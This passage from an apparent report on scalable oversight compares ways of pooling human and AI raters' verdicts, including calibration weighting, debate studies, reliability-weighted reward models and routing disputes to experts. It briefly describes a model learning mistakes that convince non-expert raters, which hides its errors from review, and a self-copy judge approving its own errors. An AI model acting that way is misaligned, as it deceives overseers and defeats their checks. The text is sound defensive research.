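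The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests how well experts judge their own uncertainty before weighting their estimates. Each expert gives a low, middle and high estimate for several quantities in her field whose true values the organisers know. She gets one score for calibration, based on how often her ranges contain the true value, and another for how narrow her ranges are. The organisers multiply the two scores to get her weight on questions whose answers are not yet known. An expert whose calibration is poor enough gets no weight.

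Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this in 2017 on 33 expert studies. They chose the weights using some of the known quantities and scored the combined estimates on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a measure that combined calibration with precision. Equal weights did better on calibration alone, so the advantage came from narrower ranges. The method was designed for quantities, so it would be better suited to estimating how many novices will complete a laboratory task than to deciding whether to accept or reject an AI's answer.

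The "surprisingly popular" rule, from Dražen Prelec and colleagues, is meant to find the right answer even when most people are wrong. Everyone answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule then picks the answer that was more common than people predicted. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) gives the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people may think so, but those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect many others to get it wrong. If 60% answer "yes" but people predicted 75% on average, then 40% answered "no" when people predicted 25%, so the rule picks "no", which is correct.

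*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) uses a simple model to explain why this works. Suppose 60% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital if it were not, and 90% would say so if it were. People who are unsure will, on average, predict a share between 60% and 90%. The actual share will therefore be lower than predicted if Philadelphia is not the capital, and higher if it is.

The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that turns out to be more popular than raters predicted. In experiments that Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, with questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21% fewer errors than simple majority voting and 24% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. It needs some raters who know the answer and also know that others don't. On a question like those in GPQA, a panel of non-specialists might include nobody who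 knows the answer, and their predictions would add nothing. The rule could be more useful when an AI makes a persuasive mistake, because a rater who spots the mistake can predict that others will fall for it, but a developer needs at least a few specialists on the panel for that.

### Voting and discussion after a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested voting and discussion with 507 people recruited through Prolific. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror molecules, supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. For each question, people chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They answered again after either seeing copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate the question over three rounds or questioning a single copy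 that argued for one side.

About half the participants began with a true belief about the general topic and half with a false one. Someone who falsely believes that no reliable supersonic aircraft has ever existed, for instance, is more likely to choose a false statement about how the US regulated such aircraft.

| What people did | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
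| Questioned one consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the debate group, 19 people changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four changed the other way, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, 16 people changed to the right answer and 18 changed to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73. However, the two groups started at different levels, and the difference between their final scores (57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy) could easily be due to chance.

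Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they answered beforehand. The difference was not significant, so it is only weak evidence that the debate corrected their wider beliefs.

The voting results came from a later analysis, in which Carro and colleagues sorted people from this experiment and two others that added a discussion into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate, but they had not voted as a group or seen each other's votes. In the weighted vote, each person's vote was weighted by the confidence they reported after the debate, with no correction for overconfidence. If two people chose one statement with confidence of 40 and 45, and a third chose the other with 90, the third person's choice would win because 90 is more than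 the combined 85.

Confidence-weighted voting was right for 45.8% of the groups before the debate and 65.3% after it. Simple majority voting rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting therefore gave the right answer in two more groups each time. With only 72 groups, that is no evidence that weighting votes by confidence works better than counting them equally.

In the three experiments that supplied the groups, single judges were right about 59% of the time after the debate. Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority of three such judges would be right about 63% of the time, and the plain vote matched that almost exactly.

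Confidence did help predict accuracy. In a pooled sample, verdicts with confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. But weighting votes by raw confidence is a crude way to use this information. If the confidence ratings were accurate probabilities, the log-odds formula would give a vote with 90% confidence 5.4 times the weight of one with 60%, while raw weighting gives it only 1.5 times the weight.

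Weighting also couldn't overcome a shared false belief. The weighted vote after the debate was right 86% of the time when most members of a group began with a true belief about the topic, but 44% of the time (up from 19%) when most began with a false one.

In a test of group discussion, 127 people read a debate and then talked online in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. The debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. After the discussion it was 62.2%, because seven people changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people each discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite sides. Their accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance, and their confidence rose by five points.

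A developer should collect votes and confidence ratings before raters talk to each other, because discussion can make people more confident without making them more accurate, and it makes their mistakes less independent. Longer discussions, or groups that include an expert, might do better. Carro and colleagues didn't recruit experts as judges, and no expert had checked the statements.

In the same study, discussion helped groups of AI judges only when the groups were diverse. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in groups of seven that used different models and personas, but fell from 51% to 48% in groups made of copies of one model.

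### Training on raters who differ in skill

When developers train a model on preferences, they combine raters' verdicts by fitting a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that a rater chooses answer A over answer B with probability

P(A over B) = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))]

This is called the Boltzmann model, and β measures the rater's reliability. A rater with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β nearly always chooses the better answer. If A is better by one point, a rater with a β of 2.20 chooses it 90% of the time, and one with a β of 0.85 chooses it 70% of the time. These values of β equal the log-odds weights of the expert and the generalists, because when the answers differ by one point, β is the log-odds that the rater chooses the better one.

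Standard training gives every rater the same β. According to *PEBS* (2026), the resulting reward model fits an average rater who may not resemble any real one. Developers can instead give each rater a separate β, but they have to estimate it. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that learns a reliability number for each annotator during training, without gold labels. The method ranked annotators correctly in all 15 tests. However, on a task with only two options, it gave an annotator with a true reliability of 0.9 a score of 0.28. That is a serious weakness for oversight, where raters often choose between two answers or accept or reject one.

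Another option is to give less weight to raters who contradict themselves when they see a question repeated or reworded, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests. But a rater who is consistently wrong would keep her full weight, as with the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index.

Weighting raters by reliability makes sense only when the question has a correct answer. On matters of taste, it would only reduce the influence of people who differ from the majority. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes using raters' judgments as evidence of a correct answer from other ways of using them.

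*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a single β for each rater is too simple, even for factual questions. A chemist may deserve a high β for chemistry and a low one for contract law. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on both the rater and the question. The learning system then has to choose which rater to ask each question, which they call the expertise problem.

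One experiment tested whether choosing teachers by expertise improves learning, using four simulated teachers who were each reliable in a different part of a task. One AI system learned to balance a pole on a cart, and another learned to make a simulated figure walk. When a randomly chosen teacher answered each question, the average score was 396 at balancing and 259 at walking. When the teacher with the most expertise on the question answered, the scores were 756 and 890. The improvement in walking was clear, but the balancing scores varied so much across five runs that chance could explain the difference.

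This was a best case, because the researchers told the system which teacher was most reliable. With real people, the system would have to learn this itself, and its early mistakes might lead it to keep asking the wrong person.

Some comparisons also fell outside every teacher's expertise. For human raters, an equivalent would be choosing between an answer that is mostly chemistry and one that is mostly law, which neither a chemist nor a lawyer can judge well. Asking only about similar pairs avoided some of these comparisons but made the balancing system perform worse (580), possibly because the pairs were too alike for it to learn much from them. Combining similarity with a preference for pairs about which the system was uncertain gave scores of 794 and 939.

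### Sending disputed answers to experts

A simpler way to allocate experts is to let generalists judge everything first. Suppose two generalists, each right 80% of the time, judge every answer independently, and an expert with 90% accuracy decides whenever they disagree. She judges 32% of the answers, and overall accuracy is 92.8%, higher than if she had judged them all alone. If the generalists are right only 70% of the time, she judges 42% of the answers and overall accuracy falls to 86.8%. This method saves the expert's time in both cases, but it is more accurate than the expert alone only if the generalists are accurate enough.

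The weakness of routing is that nobody rechecks the answers on which the generalists agree. If the 80% generalists vote together on a fifth of the answers, overall accuracy falls to 90.2% and the advantage over the expert almost disappears. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that, with AI judges too, a measure of disagreement is zero when the panel is unanimous, even if the panel is wrong. In Kohli's main experiment, 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

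Training can make this worse. If a model learns which mistakes convince generalists, they will agree to accept more of its wrong answers, so fewer of those answers will reach an expert. The developer would see fewer disputes and might think the model had improved.

She can guard against this by also sending experts a random sample of the undisputed answers. If the generalists are wrong on about 10% of these, checking 200 will give their error rate to within about 4 percentage points. She should hide the generalists' verdicts from the experts, who might otherwise go along with them. Some subjects should probably go straight to experts, because on questions like those in GPQA, even agreement between non-experts is weak evidence that they are right.

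Using a second AI judge instead of the expert costs less but may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports only small gains from passing items from one kind of AI judge to another, because the two kinds made many of the same errors.

### Combining human and AI verdicts

Berger and colleagues studied a way to use an AI's judgment without letting it influence people's judgments. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's verdict. The result always matches a majority vote among the three, but the second person works only when her vote can change the outcome.

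Across ten datasets, this method was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving the AI's advice to one person, and it did better in every dataset. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

The gains came from cases in which the AI was right. People who first disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the method was 12 points less accurate than giving people the AI's advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. People who had been right at first rejected the AI's wrong advice 80% of the time, but the second person did so only 47% of the time, often because the same cases misled both people and the AI.

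For diagnosing patients, higher average accuracy may justify missing more of the AI's mistakes. That tradeoff is less attractive for scalable oversight, which exists largely to catch those mistakes. The AI that votes should also not be a copy of the model under review, since a copy would tend to approve its own errors.

Berger and colleagues suggest having the most skilled people break ties. In the five datasets where they could compare individuals, the weakest third of raters scored 17 points higher than with AI advice when someone from the best third broke ties, and about one point lower when the tie-breaker was also from the weakest third. These figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers identified the best people from the same judgments they used to break ties, and some of those people had been lucky. A developer could avoid this by choosing tie-breakers on one set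 of cases and measuring the benefit on another.
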